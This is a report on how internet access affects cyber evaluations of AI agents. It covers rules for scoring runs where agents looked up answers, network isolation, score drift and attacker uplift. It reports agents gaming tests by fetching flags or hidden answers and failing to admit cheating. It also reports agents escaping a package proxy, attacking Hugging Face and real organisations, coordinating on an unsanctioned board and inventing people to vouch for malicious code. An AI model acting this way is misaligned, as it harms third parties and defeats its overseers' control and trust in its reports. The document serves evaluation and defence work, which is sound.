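Once testers have identified the runs in which an agent looked up the answer, they can count those runs as successes or failures, or discard them. In this invented example, two agents each make 100 runs with web search. Agent A solves 30 tasks without looking up the answer and passes 20 more by looking it up. Agent B solves 40 without looking up the answer and passes five more by looking it up.

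| Treatment of lookups | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as successes | 50/100 = 50.0% | 45/100 = 45.0% |
| Counted as failures | 30/100 = 30.0% | 40/100 = 40.0% |
| Discarded | 30/80 = 37.5% | 40/95 = 42.1% |

Agent A is ahead only if lookups count as successes. If the tester wants to know how many tasks each agent could solve without lookup, all three rules involve a guess. Let N be the number of runs, C the number of tasks solved without lookup, L the number passed by lookup, and q the share of those L tasks that the agent could have solved unaided. The score without lookup would be

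(C + qL) / N

Counting lookups as successes assumes that q is 1, and counting them as failures assumes that q is 0. Discarding them assumes that the looked-up tasks were as hard for the agent as the others, so that q equals C/(N − L). For Agent A, this gives a q of 37.5%. The true value could be lower if agents search mainly when they are stuck, or higher if they search before trying.

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated their runs with instructions not to cheat, which gives a rough idea of q. Under the strictest instructions, passes without cheating rose from 132 to 174. The increase of 42 is 54% of the 78 passes that had involved cheating, so agents could apparently have solved about half of those tasks unaided.

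For some models, the share seems to have been higher. Claude Opus 4.8 originally passed 19 of the 23 tasks, 11 of them with cheating. Its score is 35% if those 11 count as failures, 67% if they are discarded, and 83% if they count as successes. When given a milder instruction not to cheat, it passed 20 tasks (87%) without cheating. GPT-5.4 originally passed ten tasks, only two of them without cheating, which the researchers describe as a fivefold inflation of its score. But it passed nine without cheating under the milder instruction, so the original score seems to have overstated its ability by much less than fivefold. These are single runs, and the researchers estimate that a model's result could vary by about four tasks by chance.

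The overall score depends on whether failed runs that involved cheating are discarded along with the passes. In the original condition, agents cheated in 167 runs, passing 78 and failing 89. Discarding only the 78 passes gives a score of 30.8%, while discarding all 167 runs gives 38.9%. The first method is biased against agents that search, because it removes their successes and keeps their failures. The second can leave out many of the hardest tasks.

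An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large these differences can be. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when runs with cheating were discarded, and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success. Discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the estimates robust. The tasks were in software development, and in the examples METR gives, the model got hidden tests or answers out of the test environment, not from the internet.

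A tester can also score lookups according to what they found. Suppose that six of Agent A's 20 lookups found a public exploit for a real flaw, and the other 14, like all five of Agent B's, found a flag. To estimate success against systems with known flaws, the tester could count the six as successes and exclude the lookups that found a flag. Agent A would then score 36/86, or 41.9%, almost the same as Agent B's 42.1%.

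### What it costs to prevent lookup

Telling agents not to look up answers takes almost no effort. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, cheated passes fell from 78 to 30 with the milder instruction, and to 11 with a strict one that listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. But eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the strict instruction. The number of runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which agents looked for the answer in their own test environment rose from 15 to 20. Models that obey an instruction are also at a disadvantage if the tester doesn't check the others for cheating.

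Blocking websites works even if the agent ignores its instructions. CAISI cites a finding by the testing company Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many AI tests, lowered models' scores by about 15%. But an agent can easily get around a list of blocked sites by accident. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested found answers on a code-sharing site, a competition website and personal blogs, and any of these could have copies elsewhere.

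Allowing only approved sites is safer, but it cuts off legitimate help. In its cyber tests, CAISI had seen agents consult software documentation, lists of common commands and a public database of factored numbers, which helps with some code-breaking tasks. It now allows package installation and selected sites in these tests, and runs its coding tests offline.

Testers can leave web access on and read the transcripts afterwards. This takes a lot of time, but asking the agent whether it cheated is no substitute. In AISI's tests, models didn't reliably admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in question in 87% of cases.

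Searching transcripts for suspicious commands isn't enough to identify shortcuts, because the same command can be honest analysis in one run and a shortcut in another. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword detector on the command that first produced each flag. It raised an alarm for 29.0% of the flags obtained without a demonstrated exploit and 28.2% of those obtained with one.

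Language models that reviewed 1,435 attempts at competition tasks by reconstructing the whole sequence of actions gave better results. Depending on the benchmark, they found evidence of a real exploit behind 62% to 87% of the flags. Requiring that evidence lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the ranking considerably. These figures don't measure how often agents looked up flags, because an agent can also come across an exposed flag or work one out by reasoning. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine from training. Requiring evidence of an exploit may therefore be too strict for tasks that an agent can solve by reasoning alone.

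In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues generate a new random flag for each target environment, so an agent can't pass by submitting one it found online. This would have invalidated the 63 copied flags in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, but not the eight solutions based on write-ups. Some of the 63 flags also came from write-ups, and an agent whose copied flag failed could follow the write-up's method instead. Random flags are also harder to use when the flag is part of a fixed file, such as an encrypted message, because the tester would have to rebuild the file each time.

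Fresh tasks have no write-ups for agents to find. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions in 2025, and the agents solved 6.3% of those tasks and 14.4% of older ones. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised some of the older tasks, but the new ones may also have been harder. All the agents shared one team account, and the researchers' system submitted only the first correct flag for each task so that the agents wouldn't distort the rankings. Write-ups usually appear soon after a contest ends, so the tasks are no longer fresh when the next model comes out.

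A judge can reject copied exploits as well as copied flags. ExploitGym instructs its AI judges to fail an agent that reproduces a known public exploit, even if the agent captures the flag. On the kernelCTF tasks, an agent therefore gets no credit for using the competition's published solution, although an attacker could use it. The rule suits a test of exploit writing, but it would understate the danger the agent poses to unpatched systems.

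It is also unclear how well the judges catch copying. In the runs scored by two judges, they agreed on 294 of 313 tasks, and people settled the rest. The judges closely matched the researchers' hand labels, but this doesn't show that they can recognise a copy. The labels recorded only whether the exploit triggered the intended flaw, and a copied exploit would trigger it too. The judges would have particular trouble catching an exploit the model remembered from training, because the transcript would contain no search or download.

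## How test networks are closed, filtered or opened

Testers can mostly prevent an agent from looking up answers by controlling which addresses it can reach. This choice also affects how much legitimate information the agent gets, whether anyone can repeat the test, and how much harm the agent can do outside it. Access ranges from the target alone to the whole internet, with three common arrangements in between.

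| Network | Install software | Read documentation | Find advisories and public exploits | Same information on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | No | Only what the tester installed | No | Yes |
| Target and package sites | Yes | Some, inside packages | Occasionally, inside packages | Only with fixed package versions |
| Stored copy of web pages | If stored | If stored | If stored | Yes |
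| Filtered search | Depends on the filter | Mostly | Advisories mostly, exploits if the filter misses them | No |
| Open internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Target only

Even an offline harness usually needs one outside connection, because most of the strongest models run on their developers' servers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that cyber tests by default allow only a connection to the model's API, the service through which other programs use the model. Some developers offer a web search tool that runs on their servers. Blocking the agent's network doesn't switch that tool off, so the tester has to disable it separately.

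An offline agent has only the tools that the tester installed, so its score depends partly on that choice. Metasploit had this effect in the test by Luo and colleagues. Offline results are easy to repeat, because testers can save copies of the target and the agent's machine and use them with another model years later. However, the later model may have learned more about the flaws in training.

Blocking internet access can make a task impossible if a file it needs is missing. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that depended on several Google Drive links, but blocked its internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to reach the internet through a service meant for installing software. In a hacking test, a failure like this would count as a lack of skill, even though the agent failed because the tester forgot to supply a file.

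### Package sites and the ExploitGym rules

Many tests also let the agent install software. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues routed every agent's connections through a proxy that allowed access only to the test's internal network, Ubuntu's software repositories, PyPI (the main public collection of Python packages) and the sources of the tools needed to build V8. They wanted to limit security risks and to stop agents from raising their scores by searching the web.

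The permitted sites matter because ExploitGym supplies no specialised tools for analysing or exploiting flaws. An agent that needs a particular debugger has to install it. The agent may also need to build its own version of the program to study how the flaw behaves.

Blocking sites matters even more, because an agent with a search engine could look up the patch that Wang and colleagues withhold. The same is true of CyberGym's levels and any other test that gives out information in steps, since the steps mean little if the agent can fetch the next step's information itself.

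Package sites can still leak some of this information. Ubuntu's repositories include FFmpeg and OpenSSL, which Wang and colleagues name as typical targets. When Ubuntu fixes a flaw in such a program, it publishes the corrected source code and a note about the change. An agent could in principle obtain a withheld patch this way without contacting a forbidden address. Testers can check the proxy's logs to see whether any agent did. They can prevent this by copying the package sites as they were before the fix and connecting agents to the copy.

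A dated copy also makes the test easier to repeat. Live package sites add new tools and remove old ones, so an agent tested with access to them next year may have better tools than one tested today.

ExploitGym's published results all come from this one network setting, so they don't show how many more exploits Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would have produced with web search.

### Stored pages and filtered search

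A tester who wants agents to use advisories and documentation can save the pages in advance and let agents search the copies. This is as repeatable as an offline test, as long as the search program also stays the same.

Using a saved copy also lets the tester choose its date. A copy saved on the day a flaw became public might contain the advisory but no exploit, while one saved a month later might contain several write-ups. Running the same agent with both would show how much an attacker gains by waiting.

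The main difficulty is deciding what to store. If the tester picks pages with the flaw in mind, the selection itself is a hint, because an agent that finds 50 pages about one WordPress plugin will guess where to look. A large general collection avoids this but takes more work to build, and agents may struggle to find the useful pages in it. That struggle may partly explain the small gains from document stores in CRAKEN and Co-RedTeam.

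A web cache that fetches missing pages live, or passes on requests that change something, is an internet connection with extra checks rather than a stored copy. Results obtained through it depend on the date of the test, as they would with an ordinary connection. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave some research workloads a cache through which they could reach internet content under central controls. In May, agents in one workload used the cache to create a repository on Hugging Face.

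Filtered search gives the agent current information but excludes results by site, keyword or publication date. Filtering out exploits while keeping advisories is hard because some advisories include attack code. A results page may also quote text from a blocked site, and a limit on publication dates does not exclude new material added to old pages. The search company can change its index or ranking at any time, and the tester cannot restore the earlier version.

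### Why live connections make scores drift

With open internet access, an agent can read whatever an attacker could read on the day of the test. As advisories, and then public exploits and write-ups, appear after the first run, the same agent may score higher on later runs even though its ability hasn't changed.

The size of this drift depends on how quickly exploits appear and how much they help. Let e be the share of flaws that have a usable exploit online on the day of the test, a the agent's success rate on those flaws, and b its success rate on the others. The score is

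S = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Suppose an agent with web access succeeds on 80% of flaws that have public exploits and 30% of those that don't. In March, 20% of the flaws in a test have public exploits, and the agent scores 40%. By September, 60% of them do, and the same agent scores 60%. If a newer model then scores 62%, it seems to have improved on the March result by 22 points, but 20 of those points come from exploits published on the web since March.

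Running the old model again in September would reveal this, if its developer still offers it. Irregular's rule of comparing only models tested at the same time also helps, though even a two-week test can start before an advisory comes out and finish after it.

These numbers are invented, and the real size of the drift is unknown. Measuring it would require running the same model on the same flaws twice, several months apart, with live search both times. Neither the 2024 GPT-4 experiment nor the later comparisons of agents with and without search did this.

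Drift can also lower a score when a site removes a page or starts blocking automated visitors. Agents can cause drift themselves. In a July 2026 test by AISI, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

Contact between agents breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose an agent makes five attempts, one after another, each with a 10% chance of finding a solution on its own. If the attempts are independent, the average success rate is 10% and pass@5 is 41%. If each solution reaches all later attempts and always works, pass@5 is still 41%, but the average rises to 26%, which makes the agent look much more reliable than it is.

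### What a rerun needs

Wang and colleagues publish the version of each agent program, the exact model version for all but Mythos Preview, the reasoning setting and the time limit, along with their network rules. That is nearly enough to repeat a test with so few outside connections. A test with live access has to record more:

- **When each run started and ended.** The month of the test isn't precise enough if an advisory came out halfway through.
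- **Which addresses the agent could reach.** This means the full list, with package versions, and any instructions the agent had about using the internet.
- **The search tool.** The company that provides it, the filters and the number of results per query all affect what the agent sees.
- **Every query and every page the agent opened.** The text of the page matters as well as its address, because the page may change.
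- **Refused requests and stopped runs.** Readers also need to know whether a stopped run counted as a failure.

Saved pages let another tester replay the search results without a live connection, but the replay works best for the original agent. A different agent will run different searches, and the pages it would have found aren't in the collection. A fair comparison would need pages gathered from many agents' searches, or a broader collection made on the same date.

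Full logs may contain working exploits, so publishing them is risky. A tester could publish the dates, addresses and queries and show the rest only to reviewers.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July and early August 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cyber tests had acted against real systems or people. All three had removed some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The test networks differed, and only AISI had intended to give its agents open internet access.

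When OpenAI (2026) ran ExploitGym, it limited the agents' network access to installing packages through a service on its own systems, an arrangement similar to the one Wang and colleagues describe. Agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. According to an independent account by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

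This incident shows that a list of allowed sites isn't a complete barrier, because a capable agent may be able to attack the software that enforces the list or supplies the packages. It provides little evidence of how agents behave when a tester gives them internet access, since these agents weren't supposed to have any.

Task difficulty seems to have contributed. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. These two causes are hard to separate, since agents tend to work longest on the tasks they can't solve.

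AISI ran its test 122 times, with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

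Nine runs out of 43 is a high rate, but it may not be typical of Mythos 5. Most of the actions belonged to one agent's long attempt, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also set up some prompts wrongly, which led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. The prompt errors can't explain every case, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

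AISI left the agents' network unrestricted for realism and so that they could download tools, but access to a list of package sites would have been enough for the downloads. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network, and thought the attacks on outside targets were unsurprising without restrictions. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, but this did not protect systems belonging to others.

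*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to be offline, and the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open. The earliest incident dates from April, and nobody noticed until July.

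The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model eventually stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into these differences because the three models faced different situations.

Irregular's error affected other companies too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. In one case, the model attacked a real website that happened to share its name with the test's fictional target, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026). One of Anthropic's incidents began with the same kind of coincidence.

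Comparing Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, with AISI's ten in 122, or one in 12, gives almost no indication of how much an open connection increases the risk. Anthropic's total included all the runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and most of these may never have had a working connection. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, while AISI included failed attempts.

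The misconfiguration could also have distorted a comparison of results with and without internet access. A tester who used one of these runs as the "no internet" half would have been comparing two connected runs. Anthropic does not report any effect on its scores, and six runs would hardly change an average. But the prompt and the test plan both wrongly described the network as closed, so only a check of the actual connection would have revealed the error.

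### What evaluators changed

All three organisations tightened their networks. OpenAI now bars its high-risk research workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. These workloads can use a cached internet service if a workflow needs it. Other research can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. OpenAI also added a second, independent layer of network controls. It had earlier accepted that stricter controls would slow its research.

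Anthropic paused its external cyber tests and resumed them under new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt them. Under these rules, testers should confirm that the network is closed before every evaluation and watch the agent in real time. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet can turn out to be false. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they could reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of scope.

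AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. It is also introducing live monitoring and extra checks that the intended solution works.

Some of these measures will affect scores. Anthropic built a monitor that ends a run when the model aggressively probes its test environment. Probing is also a normal part of hacking, so a false alarm could stop an agent that was about to succeed. Scores from before and after such a monitor is added aren't directly comparable unless the tester reports how many runs it ended.

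The rule that tasks must be solvable creates a different problem, because strictly applied it would exclude some of the tests that best measure what an agent can do without a published answer. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that a challenge has a solution in principle, because agents often look for other routes when it doesn't. Wang and colleagues have no known exploit for many ExploitGym tasks, and they point out that this makes a model less likely to have memorised the answers. Irregular's FrontierCyber and AISI's Zero Energy network likewise have no planted solution. A tester could keep such tasks and run them only on the most tightly closed networks, but would then never learn how search would help with them.

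Anthropic now also tests for this problem before releasing a model. It gives the model a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that has no permitted solution and examines what the model does.

Better instructions might make some connected tests safer. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use. But OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even a very low rate can produce an incident. The instructions may also make the agent more cautious about legitimate attacks on the target, which would lower its score.

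The changes will probably make realistic tests with internet access rarer, especially for unreleased models without their usual safeguards, whose upper limits testers most want to know. AISI already tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with the internet off. The expected decline is an inference from the three organisations' new rules, because none of them has published how many connected tests it ran before July or has run since. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

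Testers could preserve much of that realism by letting agents read online material but not act on websites. An agent can benefit from advisories, documentation and public exploits just by reading them, whereas the most serious actions in AISI's test involved creating accounts, sending messages and submitting code. A search tool that returns text but can't log in, post or upload would provide the reading material and block most of those actions. Some risk would remain, because even requesting a page sends some data out. Using a collection of pages saved on a fixed date avoids that risk too, but the agent then misses anything published later.

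## What each setting says about an attacker with full internet access

Criminals and intelligence agencies can read any advisory, patch or exploit on the web, so an offline test never fully reproduces their situation. But they also work on flaws that have no advisory yet, or an advisory but no public exploit, and some test settings come close to those conditions.

### Matching settings to attackers

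| What the agent has | Attacker in the closest position | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the flaw | Someone looking for a flaw that nobody has published | CVE-Bench's zero-day setting, BountyBench's Detect task, FrontierCyber |
| A description or patch, but no exploit and no search | Someone working from a new advisory before an exploit is public | CVE-Bench's one-day setting, CyberGym's level 1, ExploitBench |
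| The open internet and an older flaw | Someone attacking systems whose owners haven't installed an old patch | The 2024 GPT-4 experiment |

Attackers can exploit the same flaw with different information about it. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed, and three more did so after patches came out in late July 2025. The earlier groups had to find the flaw or learn of it from someone who had, while the later three could study the patch.

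VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common each position is. VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of exploitation, recorded 495 flaws as newly exploited in the first half of 2026 and compared the date of the earliest evidence for each with the date of its CVE record.

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of CVE publication | 116 | 23.4% |
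| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 29.9% |

For 61% of the flaws, the first evidence came more than a month after the CVE record, when a write-up or exploit might already have been online. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports a similar result from another security company, Flashpoint, which found that more than 80% of the exploited flaws it had tracked over four years were already public.

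These figures count each flaw once, so a flaw that one intelligence agency used a single time counts the same as a WordPress flaw that criminals used on thousands of sites. Attackers may also have started exploiting flaws before anyone noticed, so the first row of the table is probably too low.

A flaw can have an advisory but no public exploit for days or for years. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed 11,079 public exploits for flaws with CVE identifiers and found that 14% appeared before the patch and 50% within a month after it. That older analysis covers only flaws that eventually got a public exploit. Many flaws never get one, or get one only after a long time. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found public or functional exploit code for only 19% of the 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026.

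Attackers don't always need a public exploit, though. VulnCheck (2026) reports that about a third of the 2025 CVEs used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The attackers must have written their own exploits or obtained them privately. An agent's score when it has a description but no search therefore remains relevant beyond the first few days after disclosure.

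### Where the matches break

CyberGym, BountyBench, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all give the agent source code. An attacker can easily get the source of a WordPress plugin, but not of many commercial products. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, 43 of them in technology made for businesses, where vendors often keep the source secret. Without the source, an attacker has to work from the compiled program, which is usually harder to understand. A high Detect score on open-source projects is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent could find flaws in closed-source products.

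The kind of flaw may matter too. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), which gives the security company Mandiant's advice to its clients, says that agents do well when a crash proves that an attack worked, as with memory errors. They struggle with missing permission checks and mistakes in business rules, because after a failed attempt the agent can't tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the attack was badly built. The paper gives no measurements. If this explanation is right, these flaws should be hardest to exploit without an advisory, because an agent that has read the CVE description for Tutor LMS, for example, at least knows that the missing permission check is real.

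Test targets, including those in ExploitGym and AISI's Zero Energy network, also tend to have weaker defences than a well-run company. Real defenders may filter malformed requests before they reach an application, or cut off an attacker after several failed attempts. This difference is smaller for some targets. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that espionage groups deliberately attack routers and remote-access devices, which typically lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers.

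An agent in a test also gets the target's address, whereas an attacker with an exploit for Tutor LMS 2.7.0 still has to find a site that runs it. Criminals who will take any victim can easily do this by scanning the internet for vulnerable systems. An attacker who wants to break into one particular company may find that it doesn't use the plugin or has already updated it, and even an agent that exploited every published flaw in a test would then be of little use.

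An attacker could also get in without an exploit. Kutscher reports that exploits were the most common starting point of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, but accounted for only 32%. Fraudulent phone calls accounted for 11%. Exploitation tests don't measure how well an AI system can help with those calls.

### High scores and small uplift

Even a realistic test score doesn't show how much difference the AI makes, because the attacker might have succeeded without it. That difference is the uplift:

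uplift = P(attacker with AI and internet) − P(same attacker with internet alone)

Here P is the chance that an attack succeeds. A tester measures uplift, which is easy to confuse with the access effect, by taking away the AI and keeping the information the same.

The invented figures below compare attacks on 100 websites with an old flaw and 100 websites with a new one. The old flaw has had a reliable public exploit for two years. The new flaw's advisory appeared yesterday, and there is no public exploit for it.

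| | Old flaw | New flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Connected agent on its own (the test score) | 88% | 35% |
| Attacker with internet alone | 85% | 5% |
| Same attacker with AI and internet | 90% | 40% |
| Uplift | 5 points | 35 points |

The agent scores much higher on the old flaw, but the attacker gains little from using the agent there because the public exploit already works. On the new flaw, the agent succeeds only about one time in three, but it makes the attacker eight times as likely to succeed.

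Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill. An expert might exploit the new flaw on 38% of the sites without AI and 45% with it, an uplift of 7 percentage points, compared with 35 points for a less skilled attacker using the same system. Subtracting an attacker's unaided success rate from the agent's score only approximates uplift, because a person and an agent working together may do better than either alone.

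Measuring uplift directly takes a lot of time because people have to attempt the tasks. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours for each CVE-Bench flaw. At that rate, ten people attempting all 40 flaws would need 2,000 to 9,600 hours in total, and the study would also need a second group working with AI for comparison.

Success rates also leave out the number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. If AI let the attacker in the invented example try the old exploit on 1,000 vulnerable sites in the time it used to take to try 100, break-ins would rise from 85 to 900, almost entirely because of the extra attempts.

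But that increase may be unrealistic for the old flaw. Murray and colleagues cite research by the security company Recorded Future, which found that the flaws most popular with ransomware groups almost always take only a few lines of code to exploit and are easy to build into mass scanning. Criminals can already automate such attacks without AI. A larger increase seems more likely when each target needs a slightly different exploit.

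### Is an offline score a lower bound?

AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor", partly because a real attacker would have had internet access. The argument is that an attacker with the same model can do everything the offline agent did and can also look things up. Searching can distract an agent, as the document stores sometimes did in CRAKEN, but the attacker can run it again without search.

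The argument works only if the attacker has everything that the agent had. Often this isn't so:

- **Descriptions.** Before disclosure, an attacker has no CVE description to read, so a score from the one-day setting isn't a lower bound for that attacker.
- **Source code.** Even a level 0 score on CyberGym may be too high for an attacker facing a closed-source product.
- **Triggering inputs.** An attacker who has only the advisory must first produce the kind of PoC that ExploitGym supplies, and may fail.
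- **Weaker defences.** An attacker can't switch off the target's defences, as testers sometimes do.
- **Fewer refusals.** Testers often remove a model's safeguards, while an attacker using the public version may find that it refuses to help.

Murray and colleagues set aside the last difference by assuming that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a model they can download. This assumption is reasonable for a worst-case estimate, but it may not be true of every criminal who wants to use the strongest model.

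A tester can turn these exceptions into a more cautious bound. Let S be the offline score, and let r be the share of real targets for which the attacker has at least the agent's information and faces defences no stronger than those in the test. If those targets are about as hard as the test's tasks, then

real success rate ≥ r × S

If S is 40% and r is 25%, the test supports a lower bound of 10%. The attacker's real success rate could still be above 40%, because search may help a great deal, but the offline score alone doesn't establish that.

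If a model learned about an old flaw during training, an attacker using the same model benefits from that knowledge too. The score can therefore be a lower bound for attacks on that flaw, but not for attacks on flaws published after the model was trained.

Zero Energy meets the information condition well, but it meets the condition on defences less well because of the router fault, the missing patches and the lack of human defenders. AISI's word "floor" therefore fits attackers who face a similarly defended network better than it fits attackers in general.

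A lower bound on an attacker's success also doesn't give a lower bound on uplift, the increase in success that comes from using AI. In the invented example of the old flaw, an offline agent might score 60%. An attacker with AI and internet access would then succeed at least 60% of the time, but the test would not show that the same attacker already succeeds 85% of the time without AI.

### How one risk model chose its test

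Murray and colleagues try to estimate the uplift itself. They model nine kinds of cyberattack and calculate the yearly harm from each by multiplying the number of attacking groups, the attacks per group, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first estimate these factors for attackers who have their usual tools and information but get no meaningful help from AI. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given test task.

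For factors that concern exploitation, they generally use BountyBench and choose its Detect mode as "the hardest and most relevant one" for their scenarios. The choice matters because the best Detect score in the original BountyBench paper was only 12.5%, far below the best Exploit score.

The researchers don't treat 12.5% as an attacker's chance of success. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, although the benchmark's own paper counts 40 flaws, and used the ranking to place each AI system on a scale:

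1. They took the five Detect tasks that OpenAI's Codex CLI had solved with o3, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113.
2. They counted up from the easiest task until the running total was about to pass 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would make 120.
3. They therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14th task and everything easier.

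Experts then estimated how much an AI at that ability level would help at each step of an attack. The method gives a single position on the scale even when results are uneven, but it assumes that Codex could do many easy tasks it had failed and none of the hard ones it had solved. The version for human experts, who considered only five of the tasks, also seems to contain a mistake. The text ranks one of these tasks, in the chat program LibreChat, 13th, just inside the limit, but the list and table rank it 16th, outside the limit. The next easiest task they considered ranks only third.

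Detect mode suits the two scenarios about attacks on electricity companies better than it suits some others. In both, government hackers get in through an unknown flaw in a remote-access product, so they have no advisory. An agent in Detect mode has no advisory either, although it does have source code that the hackers would probably lack.

In the very different scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, a group of about ten people exploits known flaws in websites and other systems that face the internet. Murray and colleagues assume that such a group can always obtain a suitable exploit. One of their examples is the Ghost ransomware group, which used public code and flaws catalogued as long ago as 2009. An agent tested on old flaws with web access would be in a position more like that of such a group.

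The mismatch could make the estimated uplift too low or too high. An AI system that finds no new flaws could still help these criminals adapt public exploits, while one that is very good at finding flaws might add little because they already have working exploits. However, according to VulnCheck, 56.4% of the 2025 CVEs used in ransomware attacks were first discovered because attackers were exploiting them before they were publicly known. Detect mode may therefore be relevant to some ransomware groups, though probably not to the one in this scenario.

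The baseline estimates for this scenario also show how little of an attack an exploitation test covers. The figures are the researchers' best guesses for attackers without AI, after they have found a business with a vulnerable system:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in through the flaw | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Mapping the network | 85% |
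| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping control of the infected machines | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. With ten groups each launching 200 attacks a year, and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the expected harm is $102 million a year.

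If AI made the first step certain and changed nothing else, the chance of overall success would rise from 6.4% to about 10.7%, and the yearly harm would rise to about $170 million. A large improvement in exploitation would therefore add only about 4 percentage points to the chance that a complete attack succeeds, but roughly $70 million to the yearly damage. AI could cause the same increase in harm without improving any step if it let each group make 333 attacks a year instead of 200.

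These figures are very uncertain. The researchers' range for the first step alone is 25% to 90%. They report uplift from the AI systems of the time in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the others. The results also depend on o3's 2025 score, which newer systems have probably far exceeded.

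### What the timing of real attacks shows

Security companies measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw, and the figures have fallen sharply. Kutscher gives an estimated mean time-to-exploit of −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. Help Net Security gives earlier figures from the same series, 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* also reports a fall, but its latest average is 44 days.

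| Source | Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant and Google | Mean time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Flashpoint | Average time to exploit | 745 days (2018) | 44 days (2025) |
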